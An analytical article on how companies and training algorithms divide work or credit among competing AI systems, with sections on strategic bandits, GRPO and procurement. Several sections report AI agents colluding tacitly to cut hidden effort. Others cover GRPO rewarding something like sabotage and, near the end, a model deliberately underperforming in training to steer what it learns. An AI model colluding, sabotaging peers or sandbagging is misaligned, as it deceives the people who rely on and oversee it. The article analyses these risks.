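When both suppliers do well, the manufacturer owes both a higher rating. It can't give both a larger share of a fixed order, but it can let both stop working hard. In the example, the value of a share to a supplier is the square root of the margin it brings, and half the order is worth 0.5 per period. Having half the order permanently is therefore worth 0.5/(1 − 0.9) = 5 to a supplier that makes low effort, but only 2 to one that has to keep making high effort.

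Once the ratings are high enough, the manufacturer can keep the promise only by fixing the shares permanently and asking for low effort. Li and colleagues call this a *trapping state*. The manufacturer then ignores results, and the ratings never change again. The fixed shares depend on the ratings when the state begins, and can be any split, including the whole order for either supplier. Each supplier works hard beforehand because its results influence the size of its permanent share.

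If both suppliers do badly for long enough, the ratings can instead fall into a state of lasting competition in which both always make high effort. Each period, a lottery gives the whole order to one supplier, with better odds for the higher-rated one. If one supplier gets a good result and the other a poor one, the first supplier's rating rises and the second's falls by the same amount. If their results match, the ratings usually stay the same. Lasting competition is the best outcome for the manufacturer but a bad one for the suppliers, who have to work hard and also dislike the risk of the lottery. Most combinations of ratings lie between these extremes, and the results gradually move the suppliers towards one or the other.

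In the paper's numerical example, competition between the suppliers never lasts. Wherever Li and colleagues started their simulations, the suppliers ended up making low effort with fixed shares. The manufacturer pays a margin of 0.5 per unit for goods worth 1 with high effort and 0.1 with low effort, so it earns 0.5 per period while both suppliers work and loses 0.4 per period once they stop. It accepts the later loss to get the earlier effort, but once effort drops, it would much rather end the contract. A company would find it hard to convince an AI provider that it would keep such a contract, because it will probably want to switch to newer models.

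Under Li and colleagues' condition, lasting competition is possible if high effort costs no more than about 0.17, with the other numbers unchanged. At a cost of 0.15, equally rated suppliers in lasting competition have ratings of about 2.04, and each win or loss moves a rating by 0.42. A win raises a supplier's chance of getting the whole order from 50% to about 56% until the ratings change again.

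The model also assumes that effort affects only the current period's result. That fits a supplier checking each batch for defects, but a provider's work on its assistant may improve scores for months. The provider could then reduce its effort and still score well for a while, so the company would be late to notice.

### Slackening together

The contract discourages one supplier from slacking while the other works, but it does less to stop both from slacking together. In the middle range of ratings under lasting competition, two suppliers that both make low effort are still equally likely to beat each other, so their expected ratings don't change. With an effort cost of 0.15, each saves 0.15 in that period and loses nothing on average. Li and colleagues look for contracts that each supplier will follow on its own and don't consider agreements between suppliers.

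The problem is general. If A and B make efforts *a* and *b* and the company always hands out the whole resource, their joint payoff is

1 − *a*²/2 − *b*²/2,

which is highest when both efforts are zero.

Withholding changes this. If the company withholds an average share *W*, which falls as the agents work harder, their joint payoff is 1 − *W* − *a*²/2 − *b*²/2. Even a colluding pair then wants to make some effort, to avoid losing requests to the outside system. The table uses the four rules of the standard example, each at its best level for competing agents:

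| Rule | Effort when competing | Effort when colluding | Each agent's monthly gain from colluding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target, equal division if both fail | 0.20 | 0 | 0.020 |
| Winner-take-all | 0.28 | 0 | 0.040 |
| Target, nothing if both fail | 0.31 | 0.24 | 0.003 |
| Winner-take-all with a minimum score | 0.34 | 0.22 | 0.009 |

Withholding the share from agents that miss a minimum score already raised effort when they competed, but it matters more when they can collude. Collusion removes all effort under plain winner-take-all, but only about a third of it when there is a minimum score. Agents also gain much less from colluding under a minimum score, so they have less reason to attempt it.

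The company must not lower the minimum as scores fall. If it resets the minimum each month to match the effort it has come to expect, a colluding pair will miss it a quarter of the time however little effort they make. *W* is then constant, so zero effort is again best for the pair.

Colluding systems also have to deter each other from cheating. Suppose A and B agree to make no effort under plain winner-take-all, and each will compete permanently once it catches the other working. If A cheats, its best effort is 0.28, which raises its payoff that month from 0.50 to 0.54. Once competition resumes, A gets 0.04 less each month than it would have under the agreement. If B is certain to notice at once, the agreement holds as long as A values next month's payoff at least half as much as this month's.

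But B can't see A's effort any better than the company can. An effort of 0.28 adds about 1.4 solved tasks to A's expected score on a test of 100. Even if B knows what A would score without effort, it would need about 52 monthly scores before A's average was two standard errors above that level. With a test of 400 tasks, B would need about five, partly because A would cheat by more. A more precise test therefore draws more effort from competing agents, but it also helps colluding agents catch each other cheating. The company can avoid this side effect by showing each provider only its own score.

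### Learning which system to use

A company can also adjust shares after every request. The standard model for this is the *multi-armed bandit*, named after slot machines. In each of *T* rounds, the principal picks one of several options, called arms, and receives a reward. It knows nothing about the arms in advance, so it must split the rounds between trying different arms and using the one that has done best so far.

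The usual measure of success is *regret*, which is the total reward the best single arm would have given over all *T* rounds minus the total the principal received. An algorithm has low regret if its regret grows more slowly than *T*, written *o*(*T*), so that the average regret per round shrinks towards zero. Some algorithms, such as EXP3, keep regret low even if an adversary chooses the rewards. EXP3 picks arms at random but favours those that have given high rewards.

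The arms in this model don't care whether the principal picks them. In *Multi-armed Bandit Problems with Strategic Arms* (Braverman, Mao and colleagues, 2017) they do, because the chosen arm receives a private reward between 0 and 1, passes on as much as it likes to the principal and keeps the rest. An AI provider paid a flat price per request is in a similar position, because it can answer with a good model or save money with a cheaper one. An arm gives something up only in rounds when the principal picks it, unlike in the basic model.

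Low regret does little to protect the principal against such arms. Regret compares what the principal received with what the arms actually offered, so if every arm offers nothing, the principal receives nothing and has zero regret.

Braverman and colleagues prove that for any algorithm with low regret against adversaries, there are cases where the arms have an approximate equilibrium that leaves the principal a total of only *o*(*T*) over *T* rounds. Suppose arm 1 earns 1 whenever the principal picks it, arm 2 earns 0.8, and the principal uses EXP3. If the arms compete, arm 1 passes on slightly more than 0.8, gets picked in almost every round and keeps about 0.2 per round, while arm 2 gets nothing. If neither passes anything on, EXP3 picks them about equally often, so arm 1 keeps about 0.5 per round and arm 2 about 0.4. Both arms are better off than when they compete, and the principal's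 income falls from about 0.8 per round to nothing.

The arms need a way to punish cheating. Suppose two arms each earn 1 per round and can see what the other passes on. Each passes on nothing until the other passes on something, and then passes on everything from then on. If arm 1 cheats by passing something on, arm 2 starts offering 1 per round. The low-regret guarantee, which protects the principal from an adversary, then requires the algorithm to collect almost 1 per round from whichever arm it picks, so arm 1 can keep very little.

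Arms can collude even if they see only which of them the principal picks. In the two-arm version, they aim to be picked equally often. An arm offers a tiny amount when it has fallen behind and is less likely to be picked next, and otherwise offers nothing. These small offers keep a low-regret algorithm dividing its choices almost evenly. If an arm falls too far behind, it concludes that the other has cheated and offers its full value from then on. Because the arms can see each other's shares, they can enforce the split without observing effort.

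An arm that is much better than its rival can earn more by competing than by splitting the rounds evenly. If two arms earn *m*₁ and *m*₂ per round when chosen, with *m*₁ larger, the better arm can get about *m*₁ − *m*₂ per round by competing. Braverman and colleagues show that two arms can divide the rounds in proportion to what they earn, which gives the better arm an average of *m*₁²/(*m*₁ + *m*₂) per round. This is always more than competing gives it, since *m*₁ − *m*₂ equals (*m*₁² − *m*₂²)/(*m*₁ + *m*₂). For more than two arms, they prove only that even division works, and only if the gap between the best two is small enough. It is not known whether larger groups can sustain uneven divisions.

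The theorem matters most over very long periods. In the proof for two arms, an arm tolerates a gap of at least 6√(*T*√(*T* ln *T*)) rounds before it retaliates. For the company's 1,000 monthly requests, that is about 1,700, more than the number of requests, so the theorem has no bearing on a single month. Over a million requests, the gap is about 366,000, and the principal collects at most about 61,000 out of a possible million. The arms must also know the algorithm well enough to work out their chance of being picked next. The result shows only that a bad equilibrium exists, and Braverman and colleagues leave open whether the same algorithm also has good ones.

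### Paying for the second-best

Braverman and colleagues offer a different mechanism, based on an auction in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. The principal picks each arm once and treats the amount the arm passes on as a report of its average earnings. The principal then tells the arm with the highest report what the second-highest was. It picks that arm for nearly all the remaining rounds, but drops it if it ever fails to pass on exactly that amount. In the example, arm 1 would pass on 0.8 per round and keep 0.2.

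To make honest reports worthwhile, the principal gives each arm some bonus rounds at the end, in which it may keep everything. An arm that reports *w* gets *c* + ln *w* of them on average, where *c* is a constant. If the arm really earns *m* per round and doesn't win, its total payoff is

(*m* − *w*) + *m* + (*c* + ln *w*)*m*.

The terms come from the reporting round, the one extra round every losing arm gets, and the bonus rounds. The slope with respect to *w* is −1 + *m*/*w*, which is zero when *w* = *m*, so each arm does best to report the truth, whatever the others do. The principal gets the second-best arm's average in almost every round, and Braverman and colleagues prove that no mechanism of this kind can guarantee more.

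This mechanism protects the principal from arms that each pursue their own interest, but not from arms with a common interest. Suppose one firm runs both arms in the example and there are 10,000 rounds. If the firm has arm 2 report almost nothing, arm 1 has to pass on almost nothing and keeps nearly 8,000 more, while arm 2 loses a few bonus rounds at most. The principal also learns what the arms can do only at the start, so the mechanism fails if their quality changes later, as it often does with AI systems.

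It also assumes that an arm can pass on more than it has just earned. *Strategic Multi-Armed Bandit Problems Under Debt-Free Reporting* (Ben Yahmed, Calauzènes and Perchet, 2025) drops that assumption, so an arm might be able to hide a sale but not invent one. Under the earlier mechanism, the principal's shortfall from the second-best arm's value grows in proportion to *T*^(2/3). The paper's mechanism drops weak arms gradually and reduces the worst-case growth to √*T*, apart from a logarithmic factor. But it pays the bonuses in money, which a principal with only requests to divide may not be able to do.

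### Ordinary algorithms and agents that can't see each other

Esmaeili, Shin and Slivkins (2023), in *Robust Performance Incentivizing Algorithms for Multi-Armed Bandits with Strategic Agents*, reach a more hopeful result for two common algorithms, ε-greedy and UCB (upper confidence bound). The ε-greedy algorithm usually picks the agent with the highest average reward so far and occasionally picks one at random. UCB adds a bonus to each agent's average, larger for agents it has tried less, and picks the agent with the highest total.

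In their model, an agent gains 1 each time the principal picks it and pays for any effort it makes in that round. Without effort it performs at some natural average level. It can raise its performance up to a personal maximum, or save effort by performing worse. Esmaeili and colleagues show that UCB and ε-greedy have three properties:

- *Sharp adaptivity*: an agent can keep a lasting share of the rounds only if it performs at least as well as the best honest agent, meaning one that never performs below its natural level.
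- *Monotonicity*: if an agent switches to its best performance, no other agent gets more rounds as a result.
- *Fairness*: agents that always give the top performance get roughly equal numbers of rounds.

Suppose several agents have a natural level of 0.6 and a maximum of 0.9, and everyone knows that 0.9 is the top level. Under any algorithm with these properties, it is an equilibrium for all of them to perform at 0.9 every time, which gives the principal 0.9 in almost every round. With two such agents, each gets half the rounds and keeps 0.7 from each one it gets. If one lowered its performance, it would soon lose nearly all its rounds to the other. With enough agents that can reach 0.9 (three in this example), no equilibrium gives the principal much less than this.

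Sharp adaptivity also guarantees the principal a minimum average even if the agents are not in equilibrium. If at least one agent is honest, the principal's average is at least about that agent's natural level, here 0.6, whatever the others do. An algorithm that tests every agent for a while and then commits to the winner has no such guarantee, because the winner can reduce its effort once it has been chosen. A stricter mechanism modelled on Braverman and colleagues' proposal also lacks the guarantee, because it permanently drops a top bidder after one substandard round. If two top agents each slip by accident in 1% of their rounds, it will have dropped both after about 200 rounds on average.

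Esmaeili and colleagues say that the collusion found by Braverman and colleagues doesn't arise in their model because each agent knows only its own history. It doesn't know which agent the principal picked in other rounds, or even how many rounds have passed. This assumption may suit a ride-hailing platform with thousands of drivers, but it is weak for a company with two providers. If provider A receives 500 requests a month and knows that the company hands out 1,000, it knows that provider B received the other 500. The company could make this harder to work out by sending a varying, undisclosed number of requests to an outside system.

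### When the agents are copies of one model

Suppose A and B are copies of the same model. This helps the company in some ways. Neither has a head start, so the result isn't settled in advance and neither slackens for that reason. They also tend to fail on the same tasks, and shared luck cancels out in a ranking. If half the variance of each score is common to both, competing agents exert effort of 0.40 under winner-take-all instead of 0.28.

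But copies may coordinate without any agreement or punishment. If A expects B to reason as it does and choose the same effort *e*, A's payoff under winner-take-all is 1/2 − *e*²/2, which is highest when it makes no effort. With a minimum score, it chooses an effort of 0.22, the same as a colluding agent in the table. A single provider that runs both copies would choose the same effort levels because it keeps the joint payoff. Dividing requests between two assistants from one provider therefore creates no real competition unless the provider's teams gain separately from their own assistant's share.

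The evidence on whether copies do coordinate comes mostly from pricing games, in which agents run competing firms and set prices or output over many rounds. *Tacit* collusion means keeping prices high without communicating. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) compared identical pairs of agents with pairs that differed. Identical agents kept prices above the competitive level when they were patient, meaning that they gave weight to future profits. Differences between the agents weakened collusion, both in the main experiments and in a check with OpenAI's GPT-5-mini. A difference in model size alone did not weaken it, because the larger model could set a high price and the smaller one could follow.

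A company therefore can't rely on pairing a large assistant with a small one to prevent collusion, and other differences between assistants may not help much either. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) finds that mixing models doesn't reliably disrupt collusion. It also describes an earlier experiment, closer to dividing work, in which agents based on GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 each ran a firm that could sell two products. Without communicating, each agent withdrew from the product that its rival could make more cheaply. Two coding assistants might similarly split the work, with one working hard on Python and the other on Java.

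Copies of a model don't necessarily divide the gains evenly. In *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* (2026), GPT-4 ran all five firms in a market, in three runs of 300 periods. Every firm earned at least its competitive profit, but some took more of the market than others. *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (2026) found that agents with automatically tuned instructions colluded more stably than untuned ones, and continued to do so in markets with different demand. A provider that tunes its agent for profit could unintentionally make it collude.

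Collusion is easier for pricing agents than for agents whose effort is hidden, because a rival can see a price cut and respond at once. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) added noise to a pricing game between small reasoning models, and collusion if anything became worse, although the reasoning about monthly scores implies that noise should make it harder to sustain. The models may not have been policing each other as the theory assumes. If they tend towards the same cautious choice on their own, hiding each provider's scores from the other would do little, but a minimum score would still penalise both for low effort.

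## Does training that compares answers within a group act as a contest?

A developer that divides reinforcement in training is often comparing several answers from one model rather than several systems. In reinforcement learning, a language model writes an answer, and a program or another model gives the answer a reward. The training algorithm subtracts a *baseline* from each reward to get the answer's *credit* (the technical term is advantage). It then adjusts the model's weights to make answers with positive credit more likely and answers with negative credit less likely.

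An older algorithm, proximal policy optimisation, gets its baseline from a second model that learns to predict rewards. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), which does without the second model. The language model answers each prompt several times, and the group of answers supplies the baseline:

credit = (reward − group mean) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

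Credits within a group always sum to zero because they are measured as deviations from the group's mean. One answer can therefore gain credit only if others lose it, which makes the training look like a contest.

### Eight answers to one problem

Suppose the model answers a maths problem eight times and a checker passes a fraction *p* of the answers. The standard deviation is then √(*p*(1 − *p*)), and *When Right Meets Wrong* (2026) shows that the formula reduces to √((1 − *p*)/*p*) for each success and −√(*p*/(1 − *p*)) for each failure. The last column of the table shows what each success would get if the successes split a fixed budget of 1 equally, which is the simplest of the Luce contracts.

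| Successes | Credit per success | Credit per failure | Total positive credit | Share per success, fixed budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 | – |
| 1 | 2.65 | −0.38 | 2.65 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.73 | −0.58 | 3.46 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 1 | −1 | 4 | 0.25 |
| 7 | 0.38 | −2.65 | 2.65 | 0.14 |
| 8 | 0 | – | 0 | 0.125 |

(Some implementations use the sample standard deviation, which makes all these credits about 6% smaller.)

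Under both rules, a success gets more credit when fewer other answers succeed. But GRPO has no fixed budget, so its total positive credit varies. The total is highest when half the answers pass and zero when they all pass or all fail. Failures can also get negative credit under GRPO, whereas a share of a budget can't fall below zero. If the seven other answers pass, the eighth gets 0 by passing and −2.65 by failing. Passing therefore improves its credit by 2.65, the same amount as if the other seven had failed. With the fixed budget, passing when the other seven pass would add only 0.125.

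The resemblance to a contest is also weaker than it looks in the table. Suppose a company paid assistant A according to its own score minus B's. A good month for B would lower A's pay, but each extra point A scored would still add the same amount, so A would work equally hard whatever B did. Subtracting a group mean works the same way. As long as each answer's reward depends only on that answer, the baseline makes updates less noisy without changing their average direction. Like ranking, it also corrects for an unusually hard test, because all eight answers are to the same problem and the comparison removes the effect of its difficulty.

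*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) offers some evidence for this. One of its experiments replaced the group mean with a constant, either 0, so that training only rewarded correct answers, or 1, so that it only penalised wrong ones. Models trained either way answered correctly on the first try about as often as models trained with standard GRPO. Earlier work had found an advantage in penalising only wrong answers.

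Dividing by the standard deviation shifts weight between prompts, but it doesn't make the answers compete with each other. According to *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026), when groups are large, a small improvement in the success rate *p* is weighted in proportion to 1/√(*p*(1 − *p*)). An improvement of one percentage point therefore counts about five times as much at a success rate of 1% as at 50%. A variant called Dr. GRPO leaves out the division and weights all improvements equally.

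The division can also reward luck. In a group of 16, a lone success gets a credit of 3.87, while each success gets 1 if half the group succeeds. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) points out that the lone success may be a guess, for example when only a few answers are possible, and training then strongly reinforces guessing.

### When one answer changes another's reward

A real contest arises when an answer's reward depends on the other answers in its group. Reinforcement learning often makes a model's answers more alike, so developers add bonuses for answers that differ from the others, which creates this dependence. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (Gao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) proves that the group mean changes what the model learns to do when rewards depend on the group.

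Suppose two answers both have a quality of 0.8, and the bonus makes the reward quality × (1 + 2*d*), where *d* is 1 if the answers differ and 0 if they are the same. Two different answers earn 2.4 each, and two identical ones earn 0.8 each. In both cases the rewards are equal, so both answers get zero credit and the bonus has no effect. If the second answer has a quality of 0.6 instead, the better one leads by 0.2 when they are the same and by 0.6 when they differ. The bonus then strengthens the push towards a single answer, but only when the model has produced two different ones.

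For groups of *n* answers, let own(*y*) be the average reward of an answer *y*, and let others(*y*) be the average total reward of the remaining answers when *y* is in the group. Gao and colleagues show that training favours answers with a high value of

own(*y*) + *w* × others(*y*).

To maximise the group's total reward, *w* should be 1. In REINFORCE, an older algorithm whose baseline doesn't depend on the group, *w* is 0. In GRPO without the division by the standard deviation, *w* is −1/(*n* − 1). It is negative because an answer that lowers the others' rewards also lowers the mean that GRPO subtracts as its baseline. GRPO therefore rewards something like sabotage. With a diversity bonus, an answer lowers the others' rewards by repeating them.

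If the bonus depends symmetrically on pairs of answers, GRPO gives it only (*n* − 2)/(2(*n* − 1)) of its proper weight. This fraction is zero with two answers, a third with four and three sevenths with eight, and it never reaches a half. A developer can correct this by multiplying the bonus by 3 with four answers, or by 7/3 with eight. No multiplier works with two answers, and none fully corrects a bonus that also scales with an answer's own quality, like the one in the example above.

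Gao and colleagues' remedy, Team-GRPO, credits each answer with *n* times the change it makes to the group's average reward. Suppose a group contains the answers X, X and Y, and each earns the fraction of the other answers that differ from it. The two Xs earn 0.5 each and Y earns 1, for an average of 0.67. Without Y the average would be 0, so Y's credit is 2. Without one of the Xs it would be 1, so each X's credit is −1. GRPO without the division gives 0.33 to Y and −0.17 to each X, so Team-GRPO's credits are six times as large. Team-GRPO also multiplies the credit for quality by 1.5, which accounts for part of that difference. The remaining factor of four means that, in a group of three, GRPO gives the bonus a quarter of the weight relative to quality that Team-GRPO does.

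When the reward compares pairs of answers, Team-GRPO can reuse those comparisons and needs no extra calls to a grading model. If a judge grades the whole set at once, Team-GRPO needs one extra call per answer. With only two answers, removing one leaves nothing to compare, so Team-GRPO estimates the missing figure from the remaining answer and the rest of the training batch.

### Testing the prediction

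In a simple test, Gao and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B to choose among four options with qualities *f* of 1, 0.5, 0.2 and 0. Each answer also earned a bonus equal to the fraction of the other answers that differed from it. If the model picks the options with probabilities π, two answers differ with probability 1 − Σπ², so the group's average reward is

Σ*f*π + 1 − Σπ².

At the maximum, *f* − 2π is the same for every option, which gives probabilities of about 54%, 29%, 14% and 4%. Team-GRPO came within about a percentage point of these figures for every option. GRPO with two answers always chose the best option, even when the bonus was five times as large. With eight answers it chose the best option 80% of the time and the second-best 20%. In each of the 12 runs for which the theory gave an exact prediction, the differences from the predicted probabilities added up to at most 0.018.

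The next test used survey questions from many countries. The model had to answer as a randomly chosen adult from a given country, so that its answers would match the distribution of opinions there. The squared error on new questions was 0.20 before training. With two answers per question, GRPO raised it to 0.49, because the model nearly always gave the majority view. REINFORCE lowered it to 0.13 and Team-GRPO to 0.08. With four or eight answers, GRPO's error fell to 0.18, still more than twice that of Team-GRPO.

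Gao and colleagues also trained the model to write open-ended answers, with two answers per prompt and a reward that combined quality and diversity. They then drew ten answers to each of 400 test prompts. *Utility* here is the total quality of the answers that differ from earlier ones, with later answers given less weight.

| Model | Distinct answers out of ten | Utility | Quality of the first answer |
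|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 4.33 | 4.01 | 7.58 |
| GRPO | 2.65 | 3.44 | 9.04 |
| Team-GRPO | 4.56 | 4.61 | 8.51 |

When asked for a random prime below 50, the GRPO model gave 23 in seven of ten answers, while the Team-GRPO model gave six different primes. With eight answers per prompt in training, GRPO's utility rose to 4.12, still below Team-GRPO's 4.68. Claude Sonnet 5.5, used as a separate judge, also preferred Team-GRPO's sets of answers. But the GRPO model's first answer is better on average, so it is the better choice for a user who asks only once.

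The contest does no harm when the group doesn't need variety. Gao and colleagues also calculated what happens when successful answers share a single unit of reward equally, which is the equal-division rule applied to training. GRPO then does as well as Team-GRPO with two, four or eight answers, because a correct answer is best for the group and also does best against the other answers. This result comes from exact calculations with a small set of possible answers, not from training a language model.

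### Training with tournaments

A developer can also make the reward itself a contest. *Tournament-GRPO* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) does this for long research answers, which have no answer key. A judge that grades these answers one at a time may give many of them similar scores, so the method has the judge compare them with each other.

The model being trained, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, searches the web and writes eight answers to a question. A larger model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, judges them by criteria written for that question. In one version, the answers are paired at random, the judge picks the better one in each pair, and the winners advance until one remains. Each win earns a point. The tournament takes seven calls to the judge, and the researchers repeat it up to eight times with new pairings. They rescale the total points so that the best answer gets 1 and the worst gets 0, add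 a reward for correct formatting, and apply GRPO. In another version, the answers compete in groups of four, and two from each group advance.

Each tournament of pairs awards exactly seven points, however good the answers are. The group's total before rescaling is therefore fixed, so a method that credits answers for helping the group would provide no training signal. All of the signal comes from beating other answers, which is what the developer wants here. The points also can't show whether the model is improving, so Yang and colleagues have to measure progress on a separate benchmark, Deep Research Bench.

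The untrained model scored 32.1 on that benchmark. After the second pass through the training data, the best tournament version reached 55.1, comparing every pair of answers reached 50.6, and the best method that graded answers one at a time reached 50.7. After the first pass, a tournament repeated three times scored 52.3 with 21 judge calls per question, while comparing every pair scored 46.3 with 28 calls.

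Comparing the best tournament result with the alternatives favors the tournament, because Yang and colleagues tried ten tournament settings and nearly all the results come from single training runs. The ten settings averaged 51.8 after the second pass, only about a point above the two best alternatives, and four of them scored below both. In one version, using four repeats instead of three raised the score by about seven points. The best results for pairs and for groups of four were almost identical (55.0 and 55.1), so the experiment can't show whether one winner or two is better.

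The improvement doesn't seem to come only from learning what the training judge scores highly. When a different model graded the results of the first pass, the four tournament versions it graded scored between 38.6 and 43.1, and the best alternative scored 35.5. On a set of medical questions, the best tournament version led by less than a point.

*ArenaRL* (2026) also ranks answers by tournament, but it gives them evenly spaced rewards, from 1 for first place to 0 for last. With eight answers, GRPO turns these into credits from 1.53 to −1.53, and total positive credit is always 3.49. This is the closest that training comes to dividing a fixed resource by rank. Moving up one place adds the same amount of credit anywhere in the ranking, so the incentive is not concentrated on first place.

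### Credit against a fixed level

A target-relative rule compares each answer with a level set in advance. The nearest counterpart in training is a fixed baseline. If the baseline is 0 and every correct answer earns 1, eight correct answers all get full credit, and none reduces the credit another gets. The training signal is then more like a wage for results than a fixed amount to be divided.

*CoRPO* (2025) sets the baseline at the group mean or a fixed minimum standard for a correct answer, whichever is higher. Suppose the standard is 6 and four answers score 1, 2, 3 and 4. GRPO gives positive credit to the answers that scored 3 and 4, because the mean is 2.5, but CoRPO gives none of them positive credit. If the scores are 6, 7, 8 and 9, the baseline is the mean of 7.5, and the answers compete as they do in GRPO. CoRPO keeps the comparison within the group because, according to the paper,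 a fixed standard alone puts too little pressure on correct answers to improve.

This resembles winner-take-all with a minimum score, but it affects incentives much less, because subtracting a fixed number from every reward doesn't change the average update. CoRPO mostly changes which answers a limited batch reinforces. That may help in practice, but for a different reason than a minimum score helps a company dividing requests. To reproduce the incentive of a target, a developer would have to change the reward itself, for instance by giving a reward of 1 to answers above the target and 0 to answers below it.

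A baseline can also come from the model's own past results. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) keeps a running estimate of expected reward and doesn't need groups. With Qwen3-8B, it beat GRPO by an average of 3.4 percentage points across five hard maths benchmarks. Training can therefore do well without comparing answers within a group, which is a convenient way to get a baseline.

### Several models trained side by side

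In all these methods, one model writes every answer in the group. Training that favours one answer over another updates the same weights that produced both, so no model loses to another. Models trained separately can compete in a stronger sense, because one may get computing time or training data that another would have used.

*Population-based training*, which Max Jaderberg and colleagues at DeepMind introduced in 2017, works this way. It trains many models in parallel with different settings, such as learning rates. From time to time, a poorly performing model copies the weights and settings of a better one, then changes the settings slightly. In one version, each model in the bottom fifth copies a random model from the top fifth. With ten models, the bottom two lose their places, the middle six keep theirs, and each of the top two gains one extra copy on average. The number of places is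 fixed, so the method divides them by rank, with three levels of reward. The method will also spread any trick that raises the score without making a model better.

If the systems work together on one task, a developer can instead credit each with its contribution. A system's *Shapley value*, a measure from cooperative game theory, is the amount it adds to the team's score when it joins, averaged over every order in which the systems could join. Suppose A alone would score 0.6, B alone 0.2, and the two together 1. A adds 0.6 if it joins first and 0.8 if it joins second, so its credit is 0.7, and B's is 0.3. The credits always add up to the team's score.

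*Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (Yang, Mallick and colleagues, 2025) proposes training teams of language models with Shapley credits, but reports no experiments. Its claim that copying another agent's work earns almost nothing isn't true of Shapley values in general. If A and B can each complete the task alone, each adds 1 when it joins first and nothing when it joins second, so each gets 0.5. With *k* such agents, each gets 1/*k*, which is the same as dividing a fixed budget equally among the agents that succeed.

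They also argue that sabotage doesn't benefit an agent, because it lowers the team's score. This holds if the agents need each other, and it can hold if they don't, as long as the calculation of what B could do alone removes all of A's influence. But if A does lasting damage to B's tools, B fails in that calculation too, and A's credit rises from 0.5 to 1.

Exact Shapley values take a lot of computation, since ten agents form 1,024 possible teams. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) uses an approximation called SHARP that needs less. It credits each worker with the difference between the team's result and the result without that worker. Two workers that can each do the whole task therefore get no credit, so Yang and colleagues' claim about copying does hold for this approximation. SHARP adds a reward for the team's success and one for using tools correctly, then compares each role's total across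 several attempts at the same question. On four benchmarks it averaged 32.6, compared with 30.8 for a similar method that gave every role the same final reward. One shared model played all the roles, so the experiment doesn't show how separately trained models would respond.

### Does a model have to want the credit?

Contest theory assumes agents that value a prize and work to get it. Credit in training is a number that determines how the algorithm changes the weights. A model need not know or care about this number, so it isn't a prize in this sense. In his 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, Alex Turner made this objection to a common view of reinforcement learning. He argued that a model trained with rewards will not necessarily seek reward.

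The objection rules out explaining a model's behaviour by a desire to win, but much of the mathematics doesn't depend on desire. Gao and colleagues show that GRPO makes an answer more likely when its payoff in the contest is above the model's current average, and less likely when it is below. Biologists use similar equations for traits that spread through a population because they help their carriers reproduce. Training can stop changing the model only when all the answers it still gives have equal payoffs, which is also a condition for equilibrium among players who want to win. In Gao and colleagues' experiments with four options, training ended almost exactly where this reasoning predicted.

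The marginal incentive also affects how fast a model learns. If a developer trains A and B separately and rewards each answer for beating the other model's, the average update to A depends on how much a slightly better answer would raise its chance of winning. In the basic model with noise of 1, that increase is 0.28 for equal models and 0.10 when A has a head start of 2. A strong favourite therefore learns more slowly from such a contest, even without any strategic reduction in effort. Dividing the update by the standard deviation of A's wins and losses would offset part of this difference, because a favourite's results vary less.

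The level of effort doesn't carry over unless the reward includes a penalty for effort. Announcements and threats also lose their effect. A provider that reads the company's rules may work harder to avoid losing its requests, even if the company never has to withhold any. But training changes a model only through the rewards it gives, so a penalty that no answer ever triggers teaches the model nothing. A model that knows it is in training and cares about the outcome could respond to such a threat, but it could also deliberately underperform to influence what it learns.

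## How do buyers divide work among competing suppliers and model providers?

Buyers used shares of work to motivate suppliers long before AI providers existed. In 1983 the US Air Force began an annual competition for the engines of its F-15 and F-16 fighters. Pratt & Whitney had been the only supplier, but General Electric won 75% of the first year's engines. Pratt & Whitney took 46% and 44% in the next two years before regaining first place, according to the *Los Angeles Times* article *Pratt & Whitney No. 1 in Air Force Engine Orders*.

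*Review of the Alternate Fighter Engine Competition*, by GAO, the auditor of the US Congress, found that splitting the first engine order cost more than giving all of it to either company. The Air Force expected savings in later rounds and more responsive contractors. A chart in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Competition Saves Money and Increases Capability* rates the first new engines twice as good as the old ones on reliability and maintenance. But both companies were modifying existing engines, and *The Development of the F100-PW-220 and F110-GE-100 Engines* (Camm and Glennan, 1993) lists the low technological risk of doing so among the reasons for the programme's success. The designs and the way of buying changed together, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from dividing the orders.

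### More jobs for the faster server

*Obtaining Fast Service in a Queueing System Via Performance-Based Allocation of Demand* (Cachon and Zhang, 2007) gives a cleaner but purely theoretical account of the incentive. One of its motivating cases is Sun Microsystems, which periodically scored its memory-chip suppliers and gave more business to those that improved relative to the others.

In one model, jobs arrive at random and two identical servers handle them. Each server chooses a speed and pays for that speed whether it is busy or idle. The buyer pays a price per job that it can't change, and wants to minimise the average *lead time*, the time from a job's arrival to its completion. Its only tool is the rule for assigning jobs to the servers.

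Suppose one job arrives per hour on average, the buyer pays 16 per job, and a speed of *μ* jobs per hour costs a server 4*μ*² per hour. A server with half the jobs earns 8 per hour, so the fastest speed it can afford is √2, or 1.41. Cachon and Zhang's formulas then give these results:

| Policy | Who gets the jobs | Speed of each server | Average lead time (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | Shares in proportion to speed | 0.71 | 4.8 |
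| Common queue | Whichever server is idle | 0.66 | 3.6 |
| Bell–Stidham | Shares that minimise lead time if speeds are fixed | 0.81 | 3.2 |
| Balanced | Shares that equalise the two lead times | 1.00 | 2.0 |
| Linear | Half each, adjusted steeply for any difference in speed | 1.41 | 1.1 |
| Threshold | The faster server first, the slower one only when a queue forms | 1.41 | 0.8 |

The rule that would be best if servers' speeds were fixed ranks fourth here because it gives servers too little reason to be fast. Dividing work in proportion to speed, probably the most intuitive rule, ranks last.

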